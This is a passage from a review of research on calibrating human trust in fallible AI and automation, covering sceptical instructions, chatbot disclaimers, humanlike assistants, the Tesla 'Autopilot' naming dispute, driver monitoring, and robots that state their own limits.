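Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger message on a harder task. They ran two experiments in a laboratory and two online, with 131 people in total. In two of the experiments, participants sorted coloured geometric forms into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

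In the first of two sessions, participants classified 216 images on their own. In the second, at least a day later in the laboratory experiments, they classified the same images with advice from a supposed AI. The advice had a 90 percent chance of being right for the first 72 images. Over the next 72, this fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent, before returning to 90 percent for the last 72.

Before the second session, all participants read that the AI had done very well in a test but could still make some errors. The neutral group then read that they should use its classifications. The sceptical group read that some errors might be obvious to a human, and that human intuition was useful for spotting even errors that were not obvious. This group was also told to use the AI but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

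Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. Here it describes how well people told two kinds of image apart, such as real and fake, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Participants averaged 0.95 on their own and 1.83 with the AI's advice. Their d′ was 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong, so wrong advice made them perform much worse than they did alone.

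| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′ with advice, all images | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed and was wrong | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed and was right | 74.4% | 74.0% |

The sceptical group lost slightly less from wrong advice, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They also gained slightly less from right advice, and this difference was somewhat clearer. Peters and Scharlau interpret the pattern as at most a small fall in over-reliance, along with more under-reliance. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with geometric forms, showed the benefit they had expected, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse.

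The switching rates suggest that scepticism made participants slightly more likely to change their answers overall, but no better at resisting bad advice that contradicted them. (Two of the paper's tables have the labels for switching and not switching reversed. The figures above come from a third table, which labels them correctly and splits the counts by group and by whether the advice was correct.) When the AI contradicted their answers from the first session, sceptical and neutral participants changed their answers equally often, whether the AI was right or wrong. The small differences between the groups come from images on which the AI agreed with the participant's earlier answer. Sceptical participants abandoned 9.5 percent of these shared answers when the answers were right and 35 percent when they were wrong, compared with 8.0 percent and 32 percent in the neutral group.

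The instruction did not clearly lower trust either. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times, and the two groups gave similar ratings. Experiencing the stretch of poor advice did lower trust and raise distrust in both groups, and neither recovered when the advice improved. The paper's abstract has this backwards, but trust fell according to the results, the discussion and Peters's later dissertation. A first drop in accuracy, from 90 to 75 percent, made no clear difference to the ratings. Participants had to see a longer or denser run of errors before their trust changed.

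Performance, measured as d′, fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group while the AI gave poor advice, then returned to 2.0 in both groups. People trusted the AI less at the end than at the beginning, but they seem to have used its advice about as well as before.

### Why one warning helped and the other did not

One possible reason is that the control groups had read different things. The uninformed participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments read nothing about errors, and in the second and third experiments they read only a sentence praising AI. Peters and Scharlau's neutral group had already learned that the AI could make mistakes, so their study compared a mild disclosure with a stronger one. If most of the benefit comes from the first mention of errors, adding an instruction to be sceptical would achieve little. But the neutral group had also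 read that they should use the AI's classifications, which should have widened the gap between the groups. Peters and Scharlau found hardly any gap, so the choice of control group probably isn't the whole explanation.

Participants may also have ignored the sceptical instruction, a possibility Peters (2025) considers in his doctoral dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*. To prevent this, he had laboratory participants hear the instruction and then read it, while online participants had to summarise it in their own words. They must have understood it, although they may not have thought it important. Peters also suggests that experience with the advice outweighed anything people had read beforehand, since both groups went through the same stretches of good and bad advice. If so, a warning would have to be repeated during the work, and he recommends comparing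 repetitions at random moments with repetitions just before an error.

Another difference is that the AI's errors were easier to see in the tissue task, where a person who suspected the AI only had to check which colour covered more of the sample. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working without AI misclassified 4 percent of the critical samples. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right about only two thirds of the images on their own. Someone who took the sceptical instruction seriously and looked at a face again would often have found it just as ambiguous, so it made sense to accept the AI's answer after all.

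A later experiment with similar images partly supports this account. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) measured how people divided their visual attention between images that a supposed AI had classified. The division depended on how hard the images were to categorise, not on whether the AI had classified them correctly, so with images like these, an AI's mistake does not reliably draw people's attention to the image that needs checking. Wrong classifications reduced people's overall capacity for attention, but this did not appear to help them judge the classifications.

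Whether scepticism is good advice also depends on the difficulty of the task, because the harder people find it, the more often the AI will be right when it contradicts them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where people classified tissue samples, the AI would have been right in only about one in seven disagreements, judging by the answers of people who worked alone. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, where people judged forms and faces, the AI was right in two out of three. If a warning lowers acceptance of contradicting advice by 10 percentage points, equally for right and wrong advice, people classifying tissue samples gain about 7 correct answers per 100 disagreements, while people judging forms and faces lose about 3.

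The tissue task is an easy test for a warning because people did better without the AI and could have ignored it without losing anything. Vicente and Matute give a fair reason for studying such tasks, which is that employers also introduce AI to save time or staff, even in work that people do well. But although the warning did no harm in their experiments, this doesn't show that warnings are harmless when the AI is more accurate than its users.

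The sceptical instruction also gave misleading encouragement. Peters and Scharlau told participants that intuition was a useful indicator of errors. The AI was indeed wrong more often when it contradicted a participant's earlier answer (34 percent of cases) than when it agreed (11 percent), so a disagreement was a good reason to take a second look. But the AI was still right in most disagreements, which made them a poor reason to overrule it. The instruction didn't mention this, and people need to know both facts to act sensibly.

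The two sets of experiments also differed in whether the errors followed a pattern. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong every time about one kind of sample. Anyone who caught the mistake once could watch for it afterward, and a warning gave people a reason to start looking. Peters and Scharlau decided at random whether each piece of advice would be wrong, so catching one error didn't help participants predict the next. But a pattern can also do harm by giving people a rule to copy. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's error after the AI was gone.

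Payment may also have affected the results. Peters and Scharlau promised a bonus to the three best performers in either group, whereas Vicente and Matute paid their online participants a fixed fee. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that people sought AI advice less and overrode it more often when they earned money for accuracy. The bonus could have made the neutral group more careful too, which would have reduced the added effect of the sceptical instruction. But both groups still gave in to about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

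Visible errors seem the most convincing of these explanations, since a warning can only help people catch mistakes they are able to find. But visibility cannot be enough on its own, because people who had read the caution in Vicente and Matute's third experiment still accepted nearly a third of the errors, which were as easy to see and as regular as those in the second. Vicente and Matute mention similarly disappointing results elsewhere. Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could contradict it, but participants still followed its wrong advice. Separating the explanations would require testing the same warning with easy and hard material, and with regular and random errors.

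### How to word a warning

A warning should state the system's true error rate. Telling users that a program is wrong 30 percent of the time when the true figure is 5 percent will probably make them scrutinize it more, but only by deceiving them. People who act on the inflated figure will reject good advice, and they may take the next warning less seriously if they discover the exaggeration from experience. Gaba and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning of bias, and Vicente and Matute cite this result in arguing that warnings must match a model's actual performance. They departed slightly from that rule themselves by rounding 16.7 percent up to 20, which would be unnecessary in a real product.

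The evidence slightly favours giving the rate as a share of wrong answers. "Wrong in 1 case out of 6" is as honest as "right in 5 cases out of 6", so using it has little downside, though the effect may be small.

An overall error rate can still mislead when errors cluster. The AI in the tissue experiments mislabelled every sample of one kind and labelled all the others correctly, so no individual sample had a 17 percent chance of a wrong label. If the developer knows where the system fails, the warning should describe those cases in terms users can recognise. With a warning such as "The AI often mislabels samples in which the two colours are nearly balanced", the students would have known which ten or twenty labels to check and could have accepted the rest. Vicente and Matute did not test such a message, but it is the only kind of advance warning that directly helps people tell wrong advice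 from right.

Users also need to know how the system's accuracy compares with that of people like them. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, a user who is right 97 percent of the time has good reason to overrule it when they disagree, but one who is right 66 percent of the time has good reason to defer to it. When the developer has measured how accurate users are on their own, the warning should include that figure alongside the system's.

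Finally, a warning should include a check that people can carry out, such as "Decide which colour is more common before you read the label", rather than just a general instruction to "remain sceptical". If no such check exists and users cannot see the errors for themselves, Peters and Scharlau's results give little reason to expect that an initial warning will protect them.

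## Disclaimers and statements of limits in chatbots

Peters recommended experiments in which a warning is repeated during the work, and chatbots already repeat warnings in this way. Many display a permanent notice near the conversation that the assistant can make mistakes. Some add reminders to answers on particular topics, such as that general medical information does not replace a doctor's advice. An assistant may also state a limit within its answer, for instance that it has not seen the user's test results.

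A permanent disclaimer, like any general caveat, doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Users learn from a medical or legal notice that mistakes on the subject can have serious consequences, but they usually learn nothing about the answer in front of them. An assistant's statement about its own limits can be the most useful of these messages, because a user who learns that the assistant has not seen the test results can supply them. But a language model generates that statement the same way as the rest of its answer, so the statement can also be wrong.

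### A warning beside every answer

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer on 419 people in the United States. They had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general questions: an accurate one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a glaring fabrication. In one example, the subtle version described something white as having a "pale violet hue", and the glaring version said it was neon green and that space agencies were keeping this secret.

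Each participant read 18 answers, six of each kind. For 212 participants, every answer carried the tag "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", modelled on ChatGPT's warning of September 2023. The other 207 saw no tag. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a fabrication as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

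| Answer | Average rating without tag | Average rating with tag | Detected without tag | Detected with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Glaring fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The tag lowered the ratings of fabricated answers but not of accurate ones, which suggests that it did more than make people suspicious. Because the tag was the same on both kinds of answer, readers must have told them apart themselves, and the tag probably prompted them to use knowledge they already had. Nahar and colleagues caution that their participants, mostly educated and familiar with technology, may have been better able to do this than the general public. They also cite mixed results from research on news, where one study found that warning labels reduced belief in false stories and another found that warnings reduced trust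 in true ones.

The study's conditions made it easier for the tag to work. Twelve of the 18 answers were false, so the warning was far more relevant than it would be with an ordinary chatbot. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Even so, those who saw the tag missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications.

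The experiment measured belief rather than reliance, because participants had no decisions to make based on the answers. Its closest measure of behaviour was a set of buttons for liking, disliking and sharing each answer. People who saw the tag disliked more of the fabricated answers, but they did not like or share them significantly less often.

### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how a disclaimer affects decisions. They recruited 400 people for two hard tasks and analysed the answers of 397. One task was two five-option logic questions from the American law school admission test. The other was to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question before and after reading advice from the language model GPT-4o, and could earn a small bonus for correct answers. On the logic questions,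 the researchers gave right and wrong advice equally often.

A quarter of the participants saw the model's advice unchanged. Another quarter saw the advice followed by the sentence "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and an explanation that the assistant might lack information about the user's context. A third group saw highlighting on words that the model had generated with low probability, and a fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it outright.

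These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| Form of the advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Without a stated answer | 37% | 42% |

Over-reliance fell after all three changes, but under-reliance fell only with the disclaimer. Participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 0.7 with the disclaimer and 0.3 without it, while their overall willingness to accept advice was nearly the same. This looks more like better judgement than lower trust. Participants' ratings fit this reading, since those who saw the disclaimer found the advice less helpful than the unchanged group did but did not rate it as significantly less accurate.

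The evidence for this improvement is thin. Neither the fall in over-reliance nor the fall in under-reliance was significant by itself. The ratio between the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that people accepted did rise significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons on that ratio across the two tasks, and only this one was significant. At a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in 20 comes out significant by chance. The logic task also had only two questions, and participants' final scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

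Some of the over-reliance was also harmless. Only 36 percent of first answers to the logic questions were right, so many participants who followed wrong advice swapped one wrong answer for another. Bo and colleagues count this as over-reliance because the advice brought no improvement and they think people learn more by working on questions themselves.

On the jar task, the disclaimer seems to have made people warier of the model's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. If moving more than halfway from their own estimate to the model's counts as following the advice, participants followed 61 percent of bad advice without the disclaimer and 53 percent with it. For good advice, the figures were 80 and 74 percent. Neither drop was significant. If only adopting the model's number almost exactly counts, over-reliance fell from 32 to 21 percent, which was the one clear effect. Under-reliance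 rose from 53 to 61 percent, but that rise could be due to chance.

The results may have differed between the two tasks because people could follow the instruction to verify in only one of them. A participant could reread a logic question and look for a flaw in the model's argument, but could not count the beans in a jar when some were hidden behind others. This would match the results with one-time warnings, which seemed to help most when people could see the errors for themselves. Bo and colleagues instead point to the longer, more detailed advice about jars, which may have led some participants to take the number as a shortcut and others to ignore the advice because it was too much work to read. Testing long and short advice on questions that people can check would help separate the two explanations.

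The disclaimer's reason for doubting the model did not apply to either task. Each logic question contained everything needed to answer it, and the model's errors about the jars did not come from missing information about the user's circumstances. If the disclaimer did improve judgement, its reminder to verify was probably the cause.

Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the disclaimer. Someone who asks a chatbot straight away has no answer of their own to compare with its advice, and may have less reason to act on a reminder to verify.

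### Disclaimers from humanlike assistants

The reminder in this experiment was written in the first person, as if from the assistant, while the tag in the experiment on fabricated answers was an impersonal label. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show which works better, but the apparent source of a warning probably matters, because a humanlike manner can itself encourage trust.

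*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports a study of 1,256 people who each used one of several versions of a financial advice system, some more humanlike than others. It distinguishes cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of the adviser's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on feelings of warmth and care. People who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more in both ways, and this trust led them to see less risk in following its recommendations.

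This pattern did not hold for everyone. People who knew little about finance tended to trust the adviser's competence more and see less risk when they saw it as humanlike, while those who knew a lot tended to see more risk. A humanlike adviser therefore seemed to reassure the people least able to spot bad financial advice, who are also the people least helped by a general reminder to verify it.

Reani and colleagues mainly compared people by how they perceived the adviser, not by which design they were assigned, because two people can find the same interface humanlike to different degrees. With this approach, the causation could run the other way, because someone who already trusts an adviser may be more willing to describe it as humanlike. The study also measured perceived risk, but a person who senses little risk may still decline the advice.

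Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot's design directly in the second of their drone experiments. Participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. Each robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, so that statement did not eliminate the trust advantage of looking human.

If humanlike features raise trust, removing them should lower it. Huang and Li (2023) recommend this as a method of trust dampening in *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration*. A study by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, suggests that changing only the product description would not be enough. They showed 954 people pairs of short descriptions of fictitious products, such as two recommendation systems or two health services. One description in each pair used humanlike language, in which a product might "know",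 "decide" or "tell" the user something, and the other avoided it. Participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust, or the one they thought would give better output, and some answered both questions.

Overall, participants were no more likely to choose a product when its description was humanlike. The type of product, combined with the type of humanlike language, seemed to matter more. But because participants had to pick one of the two products, the survey could not measure how much they trusted either, and some said they chose the lesser of two evils. They also did not use the products, and a conversation with a fluent, friendly assistant may affect trust in ways that a few sentences of advertising do not. The survey does suggest that replacing "the assistant knows" with "the system calculates" on a product page will do little by itself.

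A humanlike assistant can also play down its own ability. Jensen and Khan (2022) studied trust dampening by humanlike agents in *I'm Only Human*, and their title illustrates why the effect is hard to predict. A person who says "I'm only human" lowers other people's expectations but also asks them to forgive mistakes. Huang and Li describe a proposal that humanlike robots keep people's trust after errors because people come to see them as no less fallible than humans. A user who forgives an assistant's errors for this reason may keep accepting its wrong answers.

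Research on robots also gives reason to expect the opposite. In a Fortune article (2026), researchers report that people see a motionless robot's error as a technical malfunction but judge the same error by an expressive robot more like a person's misconduct. If so, a humanlike manner could make a mistake more damaging to trust. Experimenters could test which reaction chatbots produce by giving people the same statement of limits either in the assistant's voice or as a plain label, then comparing how much right and wrong advice they accept before and after an obvious error.

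### How disclaimers fail

Users may not see a disclaimer, or may stop noticing it after a while. If they never notice it, they will accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as people who had no disclaimer, and they will not be able to recall it afterwards. Reading time is a poor substitute for measuring acceptance rates and recall, because a single short sentence takes little time to read. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those without it, yet their decisions on the logic questions seem to have improved.

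Habituation looks different in the data because the disclaimer works at first and then loses its effect. Bo and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call alarm fatigue. People learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. A permanent disclaimer is especially prone to this. If a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong and someone asks it 10 questions a day, the disclaimer will appear beside 285 right answers and 15 wrong ones in a month, and the user will probably not discover all 15.

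Short experiments cannot detect whether a disclaimer loses its effect as users get used to it. Participants in the two disclaimer experiments saw the line beside at most 4 answers in one and 18 in the other, in sessions that typically lasted about 10 and 16 minutes respectively. Bo and colleagues expect static disclaimers to work best for new users or for tools that people use occasionally. A longer study could compare over-reliance in the first and eighth weeks, then change the wording or position of the line. If over-reliance rose between those weeks and fell after the change, habituation would be the likely cause.

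Other users notice the disclaimer but cannot act on it because it is too general. "Check important information" does not specify which information is doubtful or how to check it. These users become more reluctant, but their d′ does not change. The results for the jars come close to this pattern. Users who try to check and give up may also spend longer on each answer without making better decisions.

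A confident answer can also undermine the disclaimer beside it. When a chatbot gives several fluent reasons for its recommendation and then adds that it could be mistaken, the user has detailed grounds for accepting the answer but only a vague reason to doubt it. Users may remember the disclaimer and still feel more confident after following wrong advice.

Bo and colleagues looked for this by recording participants' confidence before and after the advice. Across all groups, confidence on the logic questions rose more after people wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer group did somewhat better. It was the only group in which people who followed the model's advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The disclaimer had no such benefit on the jar task. To establish that a confident tone is the cause, researchers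 would have to keep the disclaimer constant and vary how firmly the model words the same answer.

### Rewriting a vague disclaimer

Nahar and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal document that turned out to contain an invented precedent. Suppose that the program had displayed this line:

> AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

For a lawyer, nearly everything in a court document is important. The line gives no reason to examine the precedents more closely than the account of the facts, and a lawyer who has never heard of a chatbot inventing a case might assume that "mistakes" means clumsy wording or an outdated rule. A more useful notice would appear only when a draft cites cases:

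> This draft cites four court cases. The assistant sometimes invents cases or misstates what a court decided. Before you file the document, look up each case in a legal database and read the passage that is supposed to support your argument.

The new version names the task, preparing a court document, and the two likely errors, an invented case and a misstated decision. It gives a check for each error. Looking up a case takes a minute or two and shows whether it was invented. Reading the passage takes longer, but it is the only way to find out whether a real case supports the argument. The quick check comes first because people tend to skip a check that seems to require more effort than it is worth, and a lawyer with little time can at least look up the case.

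Users will probably also habituate less to the notice, since it appears only on drafts with citations. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest inserting disclaimers only when error rates are high. To find out which errors to name, the developer could have lawyers check a few hundred drafts, then state the share of citations that were invented or misdescribed. If nearly all the errors were wrong filing deadlines, the notice should be about deadlines instead.

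A specific notice, unlike a vague one, carries the risk that a lawyer who has checked four cases will feel the document is safe and overlook a wrong deadline. A test should therefore use some drafts with an invented case, some with a wrong deadline and some with no errors, and compare lawyers who see the specific notice with others who see the vague one or none. The specific notice is better if its readers catch more invented cases without missing more wrong deadlines or removing more sound citations.

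## Stating limits in cars and robots

When a machine acts physically, the user often cannot check its action before it takes effect. A driver whose car is heading for an obstacle has a few seconds to notice and take over, while a lawyer who doubts a citation can stop and look it up. A statement of limits for a car or robot therefore has to keep people watchful, or at least ready to step in, through long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

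Those periods weaken a warning that people read only once, because trust tends to grow with uneventful use, as it did with the pet-feeding robot. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 100 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day will go more than three months between reading the manual and seeing the first failure, and by then a hundred smooth trips will have made the manual's warning seem excessive.

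In studies of cars and robots, researchers record where people look, how quickly they take over and whether they crash, because they cannot count accepted and rejected answers. Over-reliance here means leaving the machine in charge when it is failing, and under-reliance means taking over when it would have worked properly.

### Two introductions to the same car

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else under certain conditions but must be ready to take over.

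In a driving-simulator experiment with a Level 3 car, 40 people received introductory information designed to either promote or lower their trust. They then spent 17 minutes on a highway, where they encountered three situations. Taking over from the car was optional in the first and third but necessary in the second to avoid hitting an obstacle. Between the situations they had another task, and the researchers recorded how they divided their attention.

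The group with the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust and looked less at the road and the instruments. In the critical situation, they took back control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group. A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 38 metres in that time. Six drivers in the trust-promoting group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split this uneven in only about 2 of 100 experiments.

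Drivers are allowed to look away in a Level 3 car, so the collisions are better evidence of excessive trust than looking away is. But the researchers compared the two introductions with each other, not with a neutral one, so the difference may reflect the harm done by praise as much as the benefit of caution. The critical situation also came within minutes of the introduction, so it is unclear how long the effect would last.

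The experiment's abstract reports that the odds of overruling the car in the two harmless situations were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the trust-promoted group. This is puzzling, because drivers who trust the car more should be readier to leave it alone. If the report is correct, the cautious introduction prevented crashes without making people take over needlessly. If the abstract has the groups reversed, the cautious introduction also made people rely on the car too little.

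### The dispute over "Autopilot"

A product's name is also introductory information, and people who never open the manual still see it. Two advocacy groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles to investigate Tesla's marketing of its Autopilot feature. They argued that Tesla's statements were likely to deceive even diligent consumers because the cars were not autonomous under California law.

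According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 and described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not operate autonomously then, and still could not when the DMV issued its decision. The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

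An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded in November that both names were misleading. According to the Daily Dot, the judge found that "Full Self-Driving Capability" would lead a reasonable consumer to a belief that was wrong both technologically and legally. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes a harsher passage, in which the judge places Tesla's naming in an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

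The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, so Tesla kept both licences.

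Tesla complied but also sued. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. According to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence of actual confusion, and that nobody can buy or use the features without repeatedly reading that they need constant supervision. No ruling had appeared in the news by mid-October 2026.

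Tesla won an appeal in a related case on 16 October. Buyers had accused it of falsely claiming that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. A federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. *Tòa phúc thẩm Mỹ hủy quyết định cho phép kiện tập thể*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, adds that customers could complete a purchase without visiting the page about Autopilot, and that the case now returns to the lower court. The ruling did not settle whether Tesla's claim was false.

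By the appeals court's reasoning, a company cannot assume that buyers read a statement of limits on its website any more than it can assume they read a boast there. Tesla's answer to the DMV is stronger on this point, because Tesla claims that its warnings reach every user. But reaching users is not enough if the product's name contradicts the warning. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" includes the caveat in the name, where it is hard to miss, yet drivers still have to reconcile "Full Self-Driving" with a duty to watch the car.

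Neither side's legal argument shows how much a name affects driving. A name can mislead buyers about what they are buying without making them less attentive on the road, and drivers who know they should supervise the car may still stop doing so. An experiment could give several groups the same car and instructions, changing only the name, then compare where drivers look and how fast they take over. The simulator results make an effect plausible, although an introduction gives people much more information than a name does.

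### Making drivers watch the road

Driver monitoring addresses the same danger without trying to change what drivers believe. A car can sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, or track the driver's eyes with a camera, and sound an alarm when attention lapses. Even a driver who is convinced that the car never fails will look up to stop the alarm.

Monitoring is therefore closer to a lockout than to trust dampening. Researchers could test whether it also lowers trust by letting drivers use a monitored car for several weeks and then switching the alarms off. Drivers who had paid attention only because of the alarms would start to look away again, while those who had come to expect failures would keep watching.

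Monitoring doesn't rely on the driver's memory, but it measures where drivers are looking better than what they understand. A driver may look straight at a stopped lorry and wait for the car to brake. One who has learned that the car often misses stationary vehicles would brake sooner, so stating specific limits remains useful even when an alarm keeps every driver's eyes on the road.

Requiring drivers to watch the road would remove the main benefit of a Level 3 system. The car can still monitor whether the driver is awake and in the seat, but the driver's willingness to respond then depends more on understanding accurately what the car can do.

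### Following a robot that had performed badly

Seeing a machine fail can also leave people's behaviour unchanged, though it should warn them more forcefully than any text. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided each participant in an ordinary navigation task, performing poorly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke. When participants then had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions, all 26 did, including those it had guided poorly.

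The robot did not state its limits, so the study did not test a dampening message. It shows that people may not apply what they have seen in one task to another. A participant could reasonably think that a robot that guides visitors badly might still know the emergency exits. People under time pressure may also prefer any instruction to none, and some may have assumed the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger.

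Following the robot may also have been reasonable if its directions led out of the building. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave by the way they had come in. These trials are better evidence of overtrust, but they had few participants, and those who did not leave by the known route include people who hesitated as well as people who obeyed the robot.

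A robot that performed badly in rehearsal would therefore need to say something about the emergency itself, such as "I do not know whether this exit is open. Leave by the door you came in." This gives people an alternative to following the robot, which they would not get from remembering its earlier failure.

### Robots that lower expectations before a task

Two early studies tested the effect of lowering people's initial expectations of a robot. In 2010, Paepcke and Takayama gave 24 people high or low expectations of a robot pet, either Pleo or AIBO. Participants with low expectations were less disappointed and judged the robot more competent, the opposite of what would happen if people saw what they had been led to see.

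Also in 2010, Lee and colleagues told 317 people in an online survey about a robot that failed at a service task. The failure badly damaged opinions of the robot and the service, but less so when the robot had warned people that it might have difficulty. Trust repair after the failure, through apologies and compensation, also limited the damage.

In both studies, lower expectations left people with a better opinion of the robot after they had dealt with it or read about its failure. This favours modest claims, but it does not show that they lower trust. It is the "trust resilience" that de Visser and colleagues hoped dampening would produce, and companies have a commercial reason to want it. To find out whether people also become better at noticing the next mistake, researchers would have to let them choose when to rely on the robot and count how often they choose badly.

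### "I Can" and "I Cannot"

A robot can also state its limits for each part of a job. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, had 32 people take apart electric car batteries with a simulated robot arm, which they saw through a mixed-reality headset. Participants placed each battery within reach and told the robot which screw to loosen. Each of the five batteries had four screws, and the number of rusty screws rose from none on the first battery to four on the last.

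The researchers told participants that the robot could certainly handle normal screws but might fail with rusty ones, and that it could cause an explosion if it hit the battery. In one run, the robot loosened every screw. In another, it failed with the rusty ones. At first it got stuck or didn't deliver screws to the bin, and finally it hit the last battery and caused a simulated explosion.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each battery. With the reliable robot, it rose from 5.2 to 6.0. With the unreliable one, it fell from 5.9 to 2.7. Even leaving out the explosion, trust fell about twice as fast with the unreliable robot as it rose with the reliable one. But after three batteries with failures, average trust was still 4.4, slightly above the middle of the scale. The largest drop came only when the battery exploded, too late for a warning to help.

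In the second phase, the robot spoke before each attempt at a rusty screw. It always succeeded with rusty screws for half the participants and always failed with them for the other half. Each participant completed one run in which the robot's statements were correct and one in which they were wrong.

| | Trust without speech | Trust with correct statements | Trust with incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|---|
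| Robot that loosened every screw | 5.81 | 5.62 ("I Can") | 4.50 ("I Cannot") |
| Robot that failed with rusty screws | 3.25 | 4.88 ("I Cannot") | 4.19 ("I Can") |

Only two of the changes from the silent runs were statistically significant. Correct warnings raised trust in the unreliable robot, and false warnings lowered trust in the reliable one. The second result supports the prediction by de Visser and colleagues that false alarms about a machine's own failures would lower trust that the machine deserved.

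People trusted a robot more after it said that it would fail. This may be because they rated their overall trust in the robot, which could include trust in what it said about itself. If the robot reliably says "I Cannot" when it can't loosen a screw, a worker can loosen that one by hand and leave the others to the robot. People may therefore trust the robot more overall while relying on it more selectively.

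The experiment could not show whether this happens, because participants had to approve every attempt, even when they hesitated after hearing "I Cannot". Familiarity may also explain part of the rise in trust, because the silent runs always came first. Trust in the unreliable robot was higher in the later runs even when it falsely said "I Can", although that difference was not significant. Trust differed by 0.7 points between correct and incorrect statements, less than half the 1.6-point rise from silence to correct warnings.

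Alhaji and colleagues suggest that a robot could deliberately give false feedback to lower excessive trust. Based on the numbers, this might work, but it has the same drawbacks as exaggerating an error rate, and a worker might then ignore a warning about an explosion.

### Before use, at the limit or at the handover

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, treat tutorials and user guides as part of the design of driving automation, which should be judged by whether they help people reach calibrated trust. Stating limits before use suits those that the machine cannot detect. If a car sometimes fails to recognise a stopped vehicle, it may not detect the error, so the driver has to know about the weakness beforehand. Telling people in advance also leaves time to explain what to do or to let them practise. The statement has failed if, after a month, drivers can still recite the limit but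 watch the road no more closely than drivers who never heard of it.

A warning at the limit, such as "lane markings are hard to see", is better when the machine can recognise the difficulty. It comes when people need it and lets them rely on the machine elsewhere, and the designer can vary its urgency. If the machine fails without warning first, it is not detecting its own limits. If people carry on as before when it warns them, it may be giving too many false alarms. If they stop using it for work it does well, the warnings may be lowering trust too broadly.

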